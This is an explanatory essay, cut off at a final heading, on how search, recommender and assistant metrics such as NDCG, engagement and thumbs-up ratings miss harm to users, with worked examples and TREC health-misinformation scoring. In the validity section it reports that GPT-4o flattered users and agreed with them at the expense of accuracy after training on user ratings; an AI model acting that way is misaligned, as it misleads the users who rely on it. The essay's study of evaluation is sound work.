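# Why relevance and helpfulness metrics do not register harm to users

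## What the scores measure and what counts as harm to a user

Developers use relevance and helpfulness metrics to judge how well a search engine, a recommender system or an AI assistant works. A search engine ranks documents for a query, a recommender system picks videos, songs or products for a person who may not have asked for anything, and an AI assistant writes an answer. All three can give people something that is on topic or holds their attention but leaves them worse off. For example, a page of cleaning tips can lead a reader to produce toxic gas in a small bathroom. Most of the standard scores measure whether an item fits the query, what the user did next, or how good an answer looked to whoever read it, and don't account for this kind of harm.

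### Three families of score

An offline ranking test of a search engine involves no live users. The testers have a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of written information needs, such as "how to get rid of bathroom mould", and a file of relevance judgments, which are labels recording how well each document matches each need. They run the engine on the documents and needs, and a formula turns the labels of the top-ranked documents into a score. The best-known formula, NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), adds up the labels, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the best possible total. Testing search engines this way is called the Cranfield method, after the Cranfield II experiment, which NIST, the US standards institute, dates to 1963 in its slides on evaluating retrieval systems.

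NIST runs TREC, a long series of workshops that supplies researchers with test collections. Under the working definition in TREC's *Data* (2000), assessors imagine writing a report on the topic and call a document relevant if they would use any piece of it, however small. The relevance label records only this judgment, as 1 or 0, and TREC treats documents that nobody judged as 0.

Recommender researchers usually hide some of the ratings or purchases in a dataset of users' histories and score an algorithm on how well it predicts them. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, reviewed 117 recommender papers from two major AI conference series and found that over 92% relied on offline experiments alone. McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006), in *Being accurate is not enough*, had already called the focus on accuracy misguided and even detrimental to the field. Nearly two decades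 later, Said, Pera and Ekstrand, in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, found that researchers had replaced one set of accuracy formulas with another and were still optimising against old data.

Behavioural measures come from live systems. For example, engineers at a video app can run an A/B test to find out whether a new ranking beats the old one. They give the new ranking to a random half of their users and compare how long each half watches. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "overall evaluation criterion" for the number by which a company decides the winner. Choosing that number is the hard part. It often measures engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

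Chatbot developers have adopted the practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B tests for every model update of a production chatbot. The developers judge success mainly by engagement breadth (roughly how many users are active) and engagement depth (how much the active users do). *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta, 2026) treats online experiments as the standard for deciding whether a change to an assistant improves engagement. Each test takes seven days, so the team built a model to predict the results in advance and trained it on a simpler event, whether the user came back for a new session within six hours.

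Helpfulness ratings are more direct. For example, a user asks an assistant to word a difficult email to a landlord, reads the draft and presses thumbs-up. The rater can also be a paid worker or another language model, and usually rates the response right after reading it. Developers use these ratings to train models as well as to test them.

### Harm as a comparison

An output harms a user when it leaves them worse off than another output the system could have given. Philosophers call the general idea the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this the most widely accepted definition of harm.

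Comparing users with their own past misses some harms. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) illustrates this with a case about surgery. Someone who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness has harmed you, even though your eyes are no worse than before. Likewise, an assistant that talks a user out of a check-up harms them by causing them to miss treatment, even if their health is the same that evening as it was that morning.

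Whether an event harms someone depends on the alternative it is compared with, and somebody has to choose that alternative. Northcott includes it in the definition of harm, so that a person is harmed when one event rather than a named alternative causes one outcome rather than a better one. The same event can then count as harm against one alternative but not another. A video that an app recommends at one in the morning may be harmful compared with a suggestion to go to bed, but harmless compared with the video that would otherwise have played. Once the alternative is fixed, whether there was harm is as objective a question as any about what would have happened. Northcott prefers to let context determine which alternatives are realistic, but this is rather loose for testing software, because two teams could pick different contexts and report different amounts of harm. A stricter rule is to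 compare only with outputs that the system could have given. This also excludes imagined worlds without ageing or disease, compared with which everybody counts as harmed.

Judging whether an answer harms a user also requires choosing a time horizon. Northcott's example is an economic policy that raises output this year and lowers it next year, which is good or bad depending on the year one cares about. Similarly, an answer can soothe a user tonight and lead them to lose a friendship by spring.

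A well-known objection is that comparing outcomes this way counts failing to benefit someone as harming them. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives an example in which Robin is worse off if Batman does not give him new golf clubs, yet Batman has not harmed him. The objection matters here because almost any answer could have been better, so an adequate answer would count as a harm when compared with a brilliant one. The article responds by separating whether harm exists from who is responsible for it. Richens and colleagues instead measure harm against a chosen default action, such as a placebo in a drug trial, while *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) builds a default level of utility into its causal model. For a search engine or an assistant, usable defaults include the same answer without the bad advice, the previous version's answer, and a refusal.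 Compared with the first of these, a dull but safe answer does no harm.

Richens and colleagues also turn the definition into a quantity. If U is how well off the user is, then

expected harm = E[max(0, U under the default − U under the action taken)]

The max matters because it counts the people made worse off without letting other people's gains cancel their losses. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while that of treatment 1 is zero. Treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died (0.4 against 0.3), so both have a net gain of 0.3. Even a score that measured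 welfare perfectly would therefore fail to show harm if it reported only the average.

Deliberate misuse and harm to third parties are separate problems from harm to users. A user who gets help with a fraud may benefit while someone else is harmed. A score could measure the user's welfare perfectly and still not reflect that harm.

### Blind, noisy and wrong-way scores

A score S does not register harm to users if S(x) = S(x′) whenever two outputs x and x′ differ only in the harm they do to users.

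Two pages on bathroom mould could be identical except that one tells the reader to mix vinegar into the bleach, which gives off chlorine gas. Both are on topic, and an assessor writing a report on mould would use something from each, so both get a 1 under TREC's rule. NDCG must therefore be the same whichever page is ranked first. This follows from how the score works, so no data is needed to show it.

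Noise in the judgements is a separate problem. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which judges who saw two near-identical documents for the same need judged them the same only 76–85% of the time. Using more judges and more queries will average out much of that error, but it will not distinguish the mould pages, because their correct labels are equal.

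A score that improves when users are harmed differs from a blind score, which doesn't respond to the harm and so gives engineers no change to interpret. A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor results, and queries per user went up by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again, and clicked more on the ads because the ordinary results were so bad. Engineers who understand this can stop rewarding increases in these numbers. The Bing team advised against deciding experiments on either number alone and made sessions per user its key measure.

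A relevance score that doesn't measure harm can still correlate with users' welfare for a while. In its slides, NIST defends the Cranfield method by noting that many techniques developed in the laboratory later improved working systems, and this is a fair defence. If the sites that answer a question best are also the careful ones, a higher NDCG will tend to go with fewer injuries. But this correlation depends on the documents in the collection. It fails once an engine starts to find pages that are both on topic and dangerous, and the score doesn't show that it has failed.

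Behavioural measures are rarely completely insensitive to harm. A user who ends up in hospital may search less that week, which would lower sessions per user very slightly. These measures miss harms that leave the recorded behaviour unchanged, and those harms have to be identified case by case.

### How harm drops out

A score can miss harm to a user in three ways: the scale has no value for harm, the evaluation doesn't ask about it, or it occurs where or when the evaluation can't detect it. The score may come from a person, a language model or a log of user behaviour.

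The relevance codes for the original Cranfield collection ran from "a complete answer to the question" down to "of no interest", so a dangerous document can score no lower than a useless one. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Kim, Hwang and Park, 2026) shows how much scores with this limit can miss. It tested six recommendation methods, all designed to learn from users' dislikes as well as their likes, on five datasets. NDCG and two similar scores, recall and hit rate, give zero both to an item the user disliked and to an item the user never saw, so a list full of disliked items scores no lower than a list of unknown ones. Even though the methods were designed to use dislikes, on four of the datasets most of them were close to chance at ranking liked items above disliked ones. One method, SIGformer, had the best NDCG on all four, but on three of them it was slightly more likely to rank the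 disliked item first. Dislike is different from harm, since people dislike harmless songs and enjoy things that hurt them, but these scores deduct nothing for either.

A rating scale with room for harm will not record it if assessors are asked about something else. TREC's assessors judge whether they would use a passage in a report, not whether a reader could safely follow it. User feedback has a related weakness. Thomas and colleagues point out that a thumbs-up comes with no explanation, and that a questionnaire collects answers only to the questions its designers thought to ask.

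Some harms happen after the measurement period or outside what the scores measure. A user who follows bad tax advice may discover the mistake a year later, long after a six-hour return window or a seven-day experiment has ended. A rater who reads an answer about painkillers does not know what else the user is taking. In *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar of 41 researchers and practitioners, Bauer, Said and Zangerle record the complaint that current evaluations often overlook side effects and long-term impact. One speaker at the seminar said that click-through rates in A/B tests often reflect only short-term behaviour.

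Some repairs take much more work than others. Rewriting raters' instructions is easy, and so is adding a negative label if someone can supply the labels. But neither change would capture harm that no rater could have observed. Detecting that harm requires follow-up over time or knowledge of the user's circumstances.

### Validity

Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, distinguish a system's apparent effectiveness, which is its score on an evaluation, from its actual effectiveness, which is its success at what people care about. Validity is the degree to which the evaluation agrees with actual effectiveness. They observe that most researchers in the field take the evaluation as given and work on raising the score, while far fewer check how closely the score matches actual effectiveness.

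The gap between a score and what it is meant to measure can be large even when the judge is a real user with a real need, whose verdict Thomas and colleagues call "gold". They write that "users can be satisfied with incorrect answers". Their main example is GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that users found sycophantic shortly after launch, meaning that it agreed with them and flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI had used expert feedback and safety evaluations alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from pilot users. The ratings were genuine, but Thomas and colleagues do not consider them a valid measure of what OpenAI was aiming for. Relying on them too heavily produced a model that failed important safety criteria.

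Agreement between two scores does not show that either one measures benefit or harm to users. A relevance metric and a click log may agree because both respond to query words in a page's title, in which case both are wrong. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) checks a new measure of search success against sessions per user in 12 experiments. The two measures agreed in seven experiments and disagreed in one, and the other four were inconclusive. This is decent evidence that the new measure follows engagement, but it does not show whether searchers were better off, because sessions per user is itself a record of behaviour.

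A more telling check is what Thomas and colleagues call a controlled degradation. The tester makes an output worse in one known respect and checks whether the evaluation prefers the original. At Microsoft they have switched off features such as spelling correction in web search and removed sources from generated answers. To test almost directly whether a score misses harm, the tester can add the line about vinegar, leave everything else alone and see whether the score changes. Varying the size of the damage also shows how sensitive the score is. The method depends on knowing for certain which version is worse, and Thomas and colleagues warn that for subjective qualities a constructed pair is weaker evidence than a real user's judgment. The answer with the vinegar line is clearly worse, but if a user is about to put their savings into a doubtful business, careful people may well disagree about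 whether an encouraging or a discouraging reply is worse.

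## How NDCG and similar ranking scores treat a harmful item

NDCG builds on a simpler quantity called discounted cumulative gain. To compute it, testers take the top K results, divide each result's relevance label by a number that grows with its position, and add up the answers:

DCG@K = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to K

A label counts in full at position 1, 0.631 times at position 2, half at position 3 and 0.289 times at position 10, on the assumption that fewer people look at results further down. Some queries have more relevant documents than others, so testers then divide by the ideal DCG, which is the total for the best possible ordering:

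NDCG@K = DCG@K / IDCG@K

NDCG lies between 0 and 1 if no label is negative. Testers average it over all queries or users and often report two cruder scores alongside it. Recall@K is the share of all relevant items that appear in the top K. Hit rate@K is 1 if at least one relevant item appears in the top K and 0 otherwise.

Many recommender tests use an even simpler version of NDCG. *SISA-Rec* (2026), a system for predicting the next item a user will choose, is typical in giving each user one target item with a label of 1 and labelling everything else in the catalogue 0. The ideal DCG is then 1, so NDCG is 1 / log₂(rank + 1) for a target inside the top K. If the next video a user watched encouraged crash dieting, that video is the only item labelled 1, and a system that ranks it first gets a perfect score.

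### The mould pages, scored three ways

Suppose a collection holds two sound pages on bathroom mould, the page that tells readers to mix vinegar into bleach, and many pages about other things. Two search engines each return three results. List 1 has a sound page, an off-topic page and the other sound page, in that order. List 2 is the same except that the harmful page replaces the off-topic one.

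| Label on the harmful page | NDCG of list 1 (off-topic page in the middle) | NDCG of list 2 (harmful page in the middle) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "not relevant" | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 1, "relevant" | 0.704 | 1.000 |
| −1, a penalty of 1 | 0.920 | 0.533 |

With a label of 0, both lists have a DCG of 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible list puts the two sound pages first and gets 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so both engines score 0.920. Even if an assessor gave the vinegar page a 0 because it was dangerous, the score would not reflect the danger, since the page counts the same as an irrelevant one about garden furniture.

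Under TREC's rule the page gets a 1. There are now three relevant pages, so the ideal DCG rises to 2.131, and list 2 gets a perfect 1.000 while list 1 drops to 0.704. A team choosing between the engines by their scores on this query would pick the one that leads people to make chlorine gas. List 2 scores higher because its middle page is on topic. The danger doesn't affect the score, and list 2 would have scored the same with a third sound page in that position.

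Collecting more relevance labels of the same kind would not make NDCG measure whether pages are safe. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new annotators per topic relabelled a well-known TREC collection from 2019. They often disagreed, yet the order of the systems barely changed. The study also scored the human annotators as if they were search engines and put a reasonable upper limit on NDCG@10 at about 0.81, which the best systems had already reached. On that collection, NDCG can no longer distinguish good search engines from human annotators.

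The penalty in the last row of the table does separate the lists. List 2 now has a DCG of 1 − 0.631 + 0.5 = 0.869, which gives an NDCG of 0.533. The score also depends on where the harmful page appears. It would be 0.080 with the page on top and 0.693 with it in third place. That seems right as long as the discount matches how far people scroll, since a page doesn't harm people who never read it.

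But with a penalty of 1, the gains from the sound pages outweigh the penalty for the harmful one. List 2, with the harmful page on top, still scores above a list of three off-topic pages, which scores 0 and hurts no one. The penalty has to reach about 2.4 before list 2 scores worse. The formula doesn't determine the right penalty, and who should set it is a separate problem.

### What else gets a zero

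Unjudged documents also get a zero, and large collections have many of them. The original Cranfield experiments used only 1,400 documents, so assessors could judge every document against every query. TREC's collections are far too big for this, so assessors read only a pool of documents that the competing systems returned. Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023), a set of slides from a German research group, reports that 22.4% of the top-ten results from a search model called ANCE had no label on a collection of questions about COVID-19. After assessors judged those results, the model's NDCG@10 rose from 0.652 to 0.735.

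Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023) note that dropping unjudged documents before scoring, instead of counting them as 0, often makes a system look better than it is. Labelling those documents for relevance corrects only the relevance score, so a dangerous page that turned out to be on topic would move from 0 to 1.

Frolov and Oseledets (2016) pointed out in *Fifty Shades of Ratings* that recommender tests give items users rejected the same zero as unseen items. Kim and colleagues have since proved that NDCG, recall and hit rate stay the same when disliked and unseen items swap places. If the liked items stay in place and all the others are shuffled, each of the others still adds zero to the DCG. The ideal DCG depends only on the cutoff K and the number of liked items, so NDCG cannot change. Recall and hit rate count only liked items, so they cannot change either. Finer grades of relevance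 don't solve this, because the standard graded scores for search also assume that no grade is below zero.

### Why testers did not simply use negative labels

From 2010 to 2014, assessors for TREC's Web Track, a yearly contest for web search engines, could give a page a label of −2. *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents* (Carmel, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 1.6% and 5.7% of the judged pages got this label, depending on the year. The official scoring program turned each label l into a gain of max(0, 2ˡ − 1), so a page labeled −2 received a gain of 0 instead of −0.75. The −2 labels therefore had no effect on the results, and contestants had no reason to remove those pages.

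*The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues, 2020) explains that negative labels make NDCG unbounded, which is probably why widely used software sets them to zero. With a penalty of 10 for the vinegar page, list 2 scores −2.95. When testers average over queries, that score cancels out almost three perfect scores.

NDCG can also exceed its usual maximum of 1 when labels are negative. Suppose a query has only two documents, both bad, with labels of −1 and −2. The better order puts the −1 first and has a DCG of −2.26, which is also the ideal DCG, so its NDCG is 1. The worse order has a DCG of −2.63, and dividing that by −2.26 gives it a higher NDCG of 1.16.

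Programmers have mostly responded by discouraging negative labels. In the documentation for *ndcg_score*, a function in the popular Python machine learning library scikit-learn, the developers warn that negative values may push the result outside the range from 0 to 1. They deprecated negative values in version 1.2 and said that using them would eventually raise an error. This is sound advice about arithmetic, but it means that anyone scoring a harmful page with the standard tool has to label it irrelevant.

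Gienapp and colleagues proposed a fix that keeps the negative labels. They compute the DCG of the worst possible ordering as well as the best, and report where the actual list falls between the two:

min-max NDCG = (DCG − worst DCG) / (best DCG − worst DCG)

For the mould pages with a penalty of 1, the worst top three has the harmful page first and off-topic pages after it, which gives a DCG of −1. List 1 then scores 0.950 and list 2 scores 0.710. The researchers found that this version kept NDCG's statistical power and was more reliable and stable than setting the negative labels to zero, so testers lose little by keeping those labels.

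### Documents that the system should never show

Min-max NDCG assumes that the system shows everything it ranks. But a search engine that recognises a dangerous page can leave it out, which is better than ranking it last. Carmel and colleagues use the term "forbidden documents" for documents that should not reach the searcher, and they show that min-max NDCG fails when a system can filter results.

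One example has two documents, labeled −1 and +2. Showing both gives a DCG of 1.37 with the good document first and 0.26 with the bad one first. Min-max normalization treats these as the best and worst possible scores. But a system that shows only the good document has a DCG of 2, so its normalized score is 1.57 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1.

Their measure, nDCGf, therefore uses different endpoints. The best possible output lists all the acceptable documents in the ideal order and no forbidden ones, and the worst lists only forbidden documents. In the example these have DCGs of 2 and −1. Showing only the good document now scores 1, showing both in the right order scores 0.79, showing both in the wrong order scores 0.42, and showing nothing scores 0.33. The score for an empty list is useful in a safety measure because any list that scores below it is worse than no answer.

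The experiment used two datasets from an online shop, with a label of −10 for anything forbidden. One had 6.4 million product reviews, 21% of which were spam. The other had 61,000 answers to customers' questions, a quarter of which crowd workers had marked as forbidden. The results below compare a trained model used only to rank, the same model with a cutoff that removed low-scoring items, and an empty page.

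| Dataset and system | NDCG with forbidden items set to 0 | nDCGf | Forbidden share of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ranking only | 0.386 | 0.589 | 25.6% |
| Reviews, ranking and filtering | 0.330 | 0.779 | 4.6% |
| Reviews, empty page | 0 | 0.611 | 0% |
| Answers, ranking only | 0.791 | 0.720 | 24.5% |
| Answers, ranking and filtering | 0.740 | 0.761 | 17.1% |
| Answers, empty page | 0 | 0.340 | 0% |

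On both datasets, the system with no filter had the highest ordinary NDCG of all the systems tested, even though about a quarter of its top three results were forbidden. It was bound to score highest because ordinary NDCG does not penalize forbidden items, so removing one does not raise the score, while removing a good item by mistake lowers it. The filter mistakenly removed 21.7% of the good reviews and 6.7% of the good answers.

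The rows for the empty page show how much the results depend on the penalty. For reviews, showing nothing scores higher than showing an unfiltered ranking, mostly because of the penalty the researchers chose. A spam review at −10 outweighs five of the most helpful reviews, which have a label of 2. The researchers wanted to punish forbidden results severely, and they describe setting the label scores well as an open challenge. Spam may deserve a much smaller penalty than 10, and the vinegar page a much larger one.

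Normalisation causes a further problem for measuring harm. Dividing by each query's own range means that the same harmful page lowers the score by different amounts on different queries. With a penalty of 1, the vinegar page in second place lowers nDCGf by 0.240 if it is the only harmful page in the collection. If there are three harmful pages on the subject, the worst possible list scores lower, which widens the range, and the page lowers nDCGf by only 0.168. Each harmful page therefore counts for less on queries where harmful pages are common. Ordinary NDCG with a negative label has a similar problem. The page lowers the score by 0.631 if there is one relevant page to be found and by 0.296 if there are three, although it is equally dangerous in both cases.

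*On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2024) raises a different objection to normalisation, proving that it can reverse the order of two systems. In a made-up example, user A has one relevant item and user B has three. System X puts A's item first and finds nothing for B. System Y finds nothing for A and puts two of B's items in positions 1 and 3. System Y has the higher average DCG (0.75 against 0.5), but X has the higher average NDCG (0.5 against 0.352). In the paper's data from a large recommendation platform, DCG without normalisation tracked the results of live experiments closely over time, while NDCG did not. This suggests that a harm score could leave out the division and add up the penalties directly, so that a given page in a given position receives the same penalty on every query.

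### Signed scores for recommenders

Research on recommenders has taken a similar approach, with dislikes in place of forbidden documents. Frolov and Oseledets reported a separate loss score that applies NDCG's arithmetic to the disliked items in a list. They also found that a standard recommendation method ignores dislikes. If a new user has rated only one film, the method recommends the same list whether the rating was two stars or five. *Revealing the Unobserved by Linking Collaborative Behavior and Side Knowledge* (2018) used the loss score again and noted that models with similar NDCG may have different loss scores.

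Kim and colleagues combined liked and disliked items in one score. Their signed NDCG counts a liked item as +1, an unseen item as 0 and a disliked item as −γ, where γ is the penalty. They used γ = 1 for their main results, and setting γ = 0 gives ordinary NDCG. To check what a model had learned, they also took pairs of items that the same user had liked and disliked and measured how often the model ranked the liked one higher. On this test of separation, a perfect model scores 1 and random ranking averages 0.5. The six methods scored as follows on Amazon-CDs, a dataset of album ratings.

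| Method | NDCG | Separation of liked from disliked | Signed NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGformer | 0.0865 | 0.486 | 0.0360 |
| NFARec | 0.0840 | 0.553 | 0.0363 |
| SiReN | 0.0810 | 0.560 | 0.0526 |
| Pone-GNN | 0.0641 | 0.565 | 0.0429 |
| SDCGCL | 0.0550 | 0.588 | 0.0341 |
| SiGRec | 0.0506 | 0.527 | 0.0203 |

Apart from SiGRec, which does badly on both NDCG and separation, the order by separation is the exact reverse of the order by NDCG. SIGformer has the highest NDCG of the six but the worst separation. XSimGCL, which ignores dislikes altogether, had a higher NDCG than any of them, at 0.0886. SiReN scores highest on signed NDCG, because SDCGCL, which separates best, finds too few liked albums to score well.

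The models had often learned more than their rankings reflected. These methods store each user and each item as a list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and rank items by the sum of the products. Much of the information is lost in that sum. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the products before they were added up. For SiGRec, the classifier scored 0.696 at telling liked albums from disliked ones, compared with 0.527 for SiGRec's own ranking.

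SIGformer's settings suggest another cause. One parameter determines how dislikes affect training, and on four of the five datasets its value pushed disliked items up relative to unseen ones. This makes sense for a model tuned on NDCG. People mostly rate albums in genres they follow, so an album they disliked is still closer to their taste than a random one, and moving it up probably moves similar albums up too. If the user likes some of those, NDCG rises, and it doesn't penalize the disliked album. On the fifth dataset, KuaiRec, a collection of short-video viewing records, the parameter has the opposite sign and SIGformer's separation is 0.891. Two other methods also separate well on KuaiRec, so the parameter can't be the whole explanation.

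Once researchers had a score that measured the problem, they could usually correct it with little loss of ordinary NDCG. Kim and colleagues trained SIGformer to predict dislikes as a side task and used the prediction to adjust its rankings. On Amazon-CDs, signed NDCG rose from 0.0355 to 0.0447 while ordinary NDCG fell from 0.0842 to 0.0829. On Epinions, a dataset of product ratings, signed NDCG nearly tripled and ordinary NDCG rose a little. On KuaiRec, however, no setting improved signed NDCG without lowering ordinary NDCG by more than 5%.

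Signed NDCG can still fall well below −1. On KuaiRec, where dislikes outnumber likes by almost six to one, a method called GFormer averaged −1.931. A user who likes only one item and whose top twenty are all disliked items would score about −7, so a few such users can dominate an average.

A model can also get a negative score even if it usually ranks liked items above disliked ones. In Kim and colleagues' results on KuaiRand, another short-video dataset, SIGformer puts the liked item first 53.8% of the time but scores −0.0075. KuaiRand has five dislikes for every four likes, so a model can prefer the liked items and still fill its top twenty with more dislikes than likes. Kim and colleagues take GFormer's score of −0.0082 on the same dataset as a sign that it ranks disliked items above liked ones, but their SIGformer results are evidence against this interpretation.

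The choice of γ matters here too, but a tester can at least see its effect. For a given list, signed NDCG falls linearly as γ rises, and it falls faster when the list has more disliked items or ranks them higher. On Amazon-CDs, the methods that handle dislikes best overtake the others at a γ of about 0.5. A tester can plot each method's score against γ and report where the lines cross, which is more honest than reporting the winner at a single value.

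### Recorded dislikes are a biased sample

Penalising dislikes works only if the record of dislikes is reasonably fair, and in ordinary data it isn't. Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation*, studied scores that count bad recommendations, including anti-precision (the share of recommended items that the user disliked) and fallout (the share of all disliked items that the system recommended). If every item had a rating, anti-precision would equal one minus precision (the share of recommended items that the user liked), so the two would always rank systems in the same order from best to worst.

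In MovieLens 1M, a standard set of film ratings, users had not rated about 83% of the films in the top tens that the systems recommended to them. On this incomplete data, precision and anti-precision mostly ranked the systems in conflicting ways, because systems with higher precision tended to have higher anti-precision too.

Popularity explains the contradiction. A popular film might have 1,000 ratings, 80% of them good, and an obscure one ten ratings, half of them good. Recommending the popular film to everybody would produce 800 recorded likes and 200 recorded dislikes, while recommending the obscure one would produce five of each. Anti-precision therefore favours the obscure film, although people who have seen it are much more likely to dislike it.

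To find out which score was wrong, Mena-Maldonado and colleagues used two music datasets with ratings for randomly chosen songs, which remove the effect of popularity. On these ratings, precision and anti-precision ranked the systems in largely the same order. When both were computed from ordinary data, precision still gave nearly the right order, but anti-precision came close to reversing it.

Any harm score that relies on logs has a serious problem, because logs don't record dislikes for items users have never seen. Signed NDCG subtracts recorded dislikes, so a system could improve its score by recommending obscure items that nobody has had the chance to reject. Asking users to rate a random sample works for songs, but it would be a bad way to find out which videos encourage self-harm, because users would have to watch them. Trained assessors can label a random sample without showing it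 to the public, which is a good reason to prefer their judgments over logs when measuring harm.

### A dislike is not a harm

Even if the data were complete and everybody agreed on the penalty, a signed score would still not measure harm, because its negative labels reflect people's tastes. In the rating datasets that Kim and colleagues used, anything under four stars counts as negative, so an album that somebody found pleasant but forgettable gets a −1. In the video datasets, the negative labels come from clicks and viewing time. Few of the people whose ratings or viewing produced these labels were meaningfully worse off.

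The opposite error, rewarding a system for showing a harmful item, is more dangerous. A signed score makes this error when the user liked the item, because the item then gets +1 whatever it does to them. In a simulation in *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026), reranking films for users in a suicidal crisis cut the harmful share of recommendations from 9.2% to zero, and NDCG fell from 0.220 to 0.150. Part of the fall came from moving comforting films up the list, and part came from removing films that users had rated highly, which would lower signed NDCG too.

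The "forbidden" label used by Carmel and colleagues comes closer to marking harm, since a person assigns it after looking at the content. But their crowd workers applied it to answers that failed to address the question, such as "I don't know", as well as to offensive or misleading ones. An answer of "I don't know" only wastes a few seconds of a shopper's time. The nDCGf formula would work unchanged if assessors gave negative labels only to content that could leave the reader worse off, with larger penalties for more serious harm.

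Even then, adding up labels item by item would miss how items affect each other's harm. If the first result warns readers never to mix bleach with vinegar, a page in second place that recommends the mixture is less likely to hurt anyone, but it lowers the score by the same amount as it would without the warning. Jeunen and colleagues state that DCG is an unbiased estimate of the reward in a live experiment only if the reward from each item does not depend on the other items in the list or on what the user saw in other sessions. The second condition assumes that no harm builds up over weeks of similar recommendations.

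Both conditions are tolerable for a one-time search, and an item-by-item penalty suits a dangerous page about a medical treatment fairly well. To label the page, an assessor has to check its advice as well as its topic, as assessors have done for health search.

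## Health search, where relevance and harm were scored separately

From 2019 to 2022, TREC ran a yearly contest that penalised search engines for returning wrong medical advice. It was called the Decision Track in its first year and the Health Misinformation Track after that. Its topics were questions about treatments, such as "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", which refers to rubbing the spray lubricant on sore joints. The official answer was no, based on a page on WD-40's British website. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and colleagues (2022) explain that the track differs from ordinary web search mainly in treating pages with incorrect information as harmful, not just irrelevant.

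### How assessors judged the pages

The engines searched more than a billion English web pages. NIST's assessors rated the pages they returned as not useful, useful or very useful to someone trying to answer the question. A very useful page was one that deserved a place in the top ten because it was detailed or its source seemed credible. Separately, the assessors recorded whether the page's answer to the question was yes, no or unclear.

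The TREC (2022) guidelines told assessors to grade a page's usefulness without considering whether it was correct, and assessors did not need to know the official answer. The organisers determined correctness afterwards by comparing the page's answer with the official one. An assessor could therefore give the top grade to a page that recommended injecting bleach, if it cited studies and explained the recommendation well. TREC used this example in a letter to the assessors halfway through the work.

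The organisers then combined the two judgments into an order of preference. Correct pages and pages with an unclear answer come first, then useless pages, then incorrect ones. Among the incorrect pages, those judged very useful come last. A useless page about arthritis wastes a few seconds, while a convincing page that recommends WD-40 may lead someone to put off real treatment. Detail and credibility make readers more likely to believe a page, which makes a correct page better but an incorrect one worse.

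In 2021 the organisers assigned numbers to this order. A very useful, correct page from an excellent source got 12, a useless page got 0, and an incorrect page got −1, −2 or −3, with −3 for the most credible source. The negative scores reflect how persuasive a page is but not how badly it could hurt someone. One of the 2021 questions was about duct tape for warts, and a credible page that wrongly recommended it would get the same −3 as one that led a reader to forgo a treatment they badly needed.

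### Compatibility

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) gives two objections to using these numbers in NDCG. NDCG would ignore the incorrect information, and the numbers only give an order, so a page with a 12 is better than a page with a 6 but not necessarily twice as good.

They used a measure called compatibility instead, which compares an engine's list with an ideal list. The calculation has four steps:

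1. Put all the pages with positive numbers in order, best first. This is the ideal helpful ranking.
2. Put all the pages with negative numbers in order, worst first. This is the ideal harmful ranking.
3. Measure how similar the engine's list is to each of the two rankings.
4. Subtract the harmful similarity from the helpful similarity.

The similarity in step 3 is a quantity called rank-biased overlap. At each depth i, the tester counts the pages that appear in the top i of both lists and divides by i. The result is a weighted average over all depths:

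similarity = (1 − p) Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × (pages shared by the two top-i lists) / i

The setting p lies between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the top of the list. If pages tie, the calculation uses the order that best matches the engine's list.

For example, suppose the list of mould pages has a sound page first, the vinegar page second and another sound page third. To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the weights and stops at depth 3. The overlaps with the helpful ranking are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, which average 0.72. The overlaps with the harmful ranking are 0, 1/2 and 1/3, which average 0.28, so the difference is 0.44. Replacing the vinegar page with an off-topic one leaves the helpful score at 0.72 and lowers the harmful score to zero. Moving the vinegar page to the top in the original list gives 0.39 for help and 0.61 for harm, a difference of −0.22.

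An empty list scores zero for both help and harm, so a list that scores higher for harm than for help is worse than no results. In 2021 a plain keyword search scored 0.122 for help and 0.144 for harm. Of the 41 fully automatic entries that year, 19 scored higher for harm than for help. The best entries, which used the official answers, scored about 0.298 for help and 0.040 for harm.

The subtraction gives harmful and helpful similarity equal weight, which brings back the problem of choosing a penalty. But the track also publishes the two scores separately, and one of the organisers' rules, that the less harmful of two equally helpful engines is better, doesn't require weighing harm against helpfulness.

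### What NDCG missed in 2022

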